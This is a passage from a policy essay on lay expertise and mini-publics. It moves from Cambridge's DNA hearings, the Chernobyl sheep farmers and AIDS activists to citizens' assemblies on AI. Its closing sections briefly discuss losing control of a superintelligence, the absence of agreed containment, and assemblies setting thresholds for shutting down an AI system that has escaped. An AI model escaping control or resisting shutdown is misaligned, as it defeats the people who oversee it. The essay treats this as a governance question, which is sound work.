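Scientists in Cambridge expected the rules to hold them back. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university that the city banned research the federal government allowed. Yet Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and Scheffler argues that the city's regulations helped.

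Biogen was one of the first companies to arrive in Cambridge, in 1980. Its managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. They knew Cambridge had stricter rules than other cities, but according to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" there, while nobody knew what the neighbouring cities would do.

A rival company, the Genetics Institute, planned a laboratory in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. It told the city that early fears about the technology had come from Marxists and publicity-seeking politicians, and one of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. The 200 residents who came to discuss the plan were not reassured, and Somerville refused a permit. The company went to Boston, met more opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

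Scheffler's account doesn't quite support the idea that months of careful deliberation made the people of Cambridge more trusting than their neighbours. When Biogen applied to open in 1980, a former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". She had helped to approve university research but didn't think that her approval covered a factory. Two years later nobody came to object to Biogen's expansion, but by then the city badly wanted jobs and taxes. Vellucci told the head of the Genetics Institute in private, "I'm going to roast you", and added that he wanted the company to come.

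Some of the people who now praise the hearings also profited from them. David Clem, who was on the council in 1976, became a major property developer for biotechnology companies. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had testified about the dangers, told GBH News that he would have liked stronger rules but thought the city's rules were a step forward.

### Farmers who knew their sheep

The Cambridge board had to learn its subject from the beginning. In other cases lay people already knew something that the experts did not.

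In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on the hills of northern England. The government first said the caesium would have no effect. In June it banned farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely.

Three weeks was a reasonable estimate given the scientists' assumptions. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. Lambs lose half their caesium about every 12 days. If they took in no more, a lamb at 1,500 would fall below the limit in a week, and one at 3,300 within three weeks.

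But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had relied on studies of clay soil, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills had acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept ingesting it. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, describes an experiment in which scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on some plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to see whether it helped. Farmers warned them that these sheep were used to roaming freely and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

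The farmers' knowledge had limits too. Their experience with sheep didn't show how caesium behaves in peat, which took scientists about two years to work out. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. They had good reason to be suspicious, since the authorities had covered up the extent of a fire there in 1957, but neither the cover-up nor their knowledge of sheep could establish where the caesium came from.

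Nisbet describes how the two groups gradually learned to work together. Farmers helped measure the radioactivity in their sheep and discussed the results. They came to trust local scientists who spoke plainly and admitted what they didn't know, though they never trusted the central government. In the end, experts had to calculate how much radiation people would receive from eating the lamb. The average was less than a tenth of the limit for the public, and after a consultation the government lifted the restrictions.

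### Patients who changed drug trials

The sheep farmers offered knowledge they already had, but American AIDS activists in the 1980s learned enough about medical research to argue with researchers. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes how the activists won credibility with researchers and officials and changed the way researchers tested drugs. Joubert's summary of the paper, also titled *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, adds that no treatments for AIDS were available at the time.

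One of them, a San Francisco activist named Delaney, had earlier taken an experimental drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The trial ended early because of such side effects. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Delaney thought the cure justified the damage and wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth taking. This is the argument from consent again, made by someone who would otherwise have had no treatment.

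Patients may also know whether a trial will work. Suppose researchers forbid participants to take any other drug, so that they can identify what caused an improvement. Participants can tell the researchers whether people who expect to die will obey the rule. If many would secretly break it, the trial could produce the wrong result, however good its statistics. The researchers would need to know this even if they cared only about accuracy.

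However, an activist who can argue with virologists is no longer a typical patient. He may now see the disease as researchers do, and patients who have had less time to study it may want something different.

### Doing science and discussing it

*Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise that are useful for comparing these cases. "Contributory expertise" means knowing enough to do the science, while "interactional expertise" means knowing enough to discuss it competently, much as an art critic can judge paintings without being able to paint.

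By this standard, the farmers had contributory expertise about hill sheep, which the scientists needed and lacked. The activists acquired interactional expertise in medicine. The Cambridge board acquired a little in biology, enough for its members to ask a biologist sensible questions and tell whether he had answered them, but not enough to run Harvard's laboratory.

Collins and Evans distinguish both kinds of expertise from the rights people have because a decision affects them. A family living beside the laboratory had a right to be heard even if none of them understood DNA. A physicist with no training in biology had the same right and no more, since Collins and Evans give scientists no special authority outside their specialism. They also recognise that someone without qualifications can be an expert through experience.

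This last point matters a great deal for AI. A nurse may know that her hospital's AI system fails at night, when the ward is short of staff, and its designers may not. A teacher may know how pupils really use chatbots. The public therefore includes many people who, like Wynne's farmers, have practical knowledge, in this case of how AI is used now. But nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so neither lay people nor experts have practical experience of controlling one.

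### How a panel on AI works

Sullivan chose the members of the Cambridge board himself. Organisers of a modern mini-public usually try to avoid this by drawing lots:

1. They invite a large number of people at random. From those who accept, they choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar respects.
2. The members read briefing material and question experts who disagree with one another.
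3. They discuss the subject in small groups, usually with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating.
4. In a citizens' assembly, they write recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, a method that Stanford University uses, they answer the same survey before and after the discussions.

Several groups have tried involving lay people in decisions about AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describe two deliberative polls that Stanford ran in late 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* mentions a project in which members of the public worked with Anthropic to draft a "constitution", a list of principles for AI.

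| Panel | Participants | Subject | Who organised or sponsored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national poll, October 2025 | 202 from across the country and 52 from Colorado | A Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people | Stanford |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users | Stanford, with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies |
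| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40, who made 20 proposals | AI in general | A university AI centre |
| Public constitution | About 1,000 | Principles for AI to follow | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |

A small assembly may be useful for coming up with proposals, but its votes are a poor measure of how popular they would be. Suppose 60% of an assembly of 40 people support a proposal. Even if the organisers chose the members at random, support among an equally well-informed public could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. With 202 people, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

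Deliberative polls try to measure how much discussion changes people's minds. For the national poll, Stanford compared the participants with control groups. In a hypothetical case, support for a new rule rises from 50% to 65% among participants and from 50% to 55% in a similar group that didn't take part. Something other than the discussions, such as the news, probably accounts for 5 of the participants' 15 points, and the discussions account for about 10.

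A control group cannot show whether the 10 points reflect learning or suggestibility, but the tests that would distinguish them in readers of a single article would also work here.

According to Tech Policy Press, two forums on chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries. A recurring theme was that participants accepted various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. This condition is close to the informed consent a doctor needs from a patient, but agreeing to use a chatbot is very different from agreeing to a risk of extinction.

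### Who chooses the question and the speakers

A common objection to mini-publics is that the organisers can decide the result in advance by choosing what to ask. The industry-wide forum gives this objection some support. One of Meta's guiding questions was "How should AI agents be used?" and another was where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will build agents and people will use them. A participant who thought companies should not release them would have had to reject the questions.

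The Cambridge board had more freedom, because it could have recommended forbidding the research. But Sullivan's instructions limited it to public health, and the board declared that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, such as whether people ought to redesign living things, were outside its task.

Choosing the speakers gives organisers just as much influence. All members of a panel hear the same presentations, so they can easily make the same mistake, unlike the independent voters in Condorcet's theorem. It is also not obvious what a balanced list of speakers would look like for AI risk. An organiser who invited Yudkowsky and LeCun would give equal time to two unusual views, and many researchers hold neither.

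Collins and Evans warn that outsiders often become more certain about science than the specialists are, because they hear a simplified version that leaves out most of the doubts. A panel that spends a weekend on AI could come away more confident than the experts who briefed it.

Researchers could test how much the choice of speakers matters by running two panels on the same question and letting people with opposing views of AI risk each choose the speakers for one. If both panels made similar recommendations, the objection would be much weaker. If they disagreed, their recommendations would mainly reflect who had been invited to speak.

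### Whether anyone has to listen

Sponsors may also ignore a panel whose answer they dislike. The Cambridge board was not ignored, because the council that had asked for its advice could make laws and could not easily decide without it. Vellucci voted for the final ordinance even though he had wanted a ban.

Companies that sponsor a forum are under no such pressure. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the university's deliberation lab, wrote that the industry-wide forum lets companies draw on the public's views to develop products that are "responsive to public opinion". That statement expresses a hope but does not commit the companies to act on those views. The organisers promised to publish the results, which at least lets outsiders check whether the companies followed them. A sponsor could make a firmer commitment by promising beforehand to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly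 why it did not.

Governments can ignore panels too, and some supporters of public participation are still trying to persuade them to hold a panel at all. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* describes recommendations to the Scottish and British governments that came out of a one-day event.

### Judging something that has never happened

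The most serious doubt about using mini-publics for AI risk is that Stanford's forums have dealt with things people can already picture, such as chatbots, agents and automated decisions. People can easily imagine an algorithm wrongly refusing them a loan. Losing control of a superintelligence is much harder to imagine, so they may rely on what they have seen in films.

The Cambridge board is a partial answer to this, because it also had to judge a danger nobody had seen. No engineered organism had ever escaped and caused an epidemic, and the mayor was talking about *Frankenstein*. The members still reached a moderate conclusion that both sides respected.

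The lay people who judged research on bacteria had an easier task, in some important ways, than a panel judging superintelligence would. Biologists had studied bacteria for a century, could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and knew how to build physical barriers. AI experts don't agree on any containment that would hold a machine far more intelligent than its makers. A panel that asked for the equivalent of a P3 laboratory might be told that there isn't one, though that would be useful for the public to learn.

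*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests giving assemblies only the parts of the problem that suit them. Assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to finding out why an AI system has just gone wrong, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. This is a version of the compromise in which the public sets the goals and experts choose the means, and it has the same weakness. The Cambridge board made technical decisions as well as value judgments. It chose a particular strain of bacteria, and one of its most valuable contributions was insisting on a technical precaution that the federal government had not required.

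The essay's best idea is that an assembly of ordinary people could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone. For example, it could decide how strong the evidence of an escape would have to be before a regulator could shut down an AI system that millions of people rely on. If a system did escape, engineers would find out what had happened and officials would act at once within those limits. Another assembly could later judge whether the officials had kept to them.
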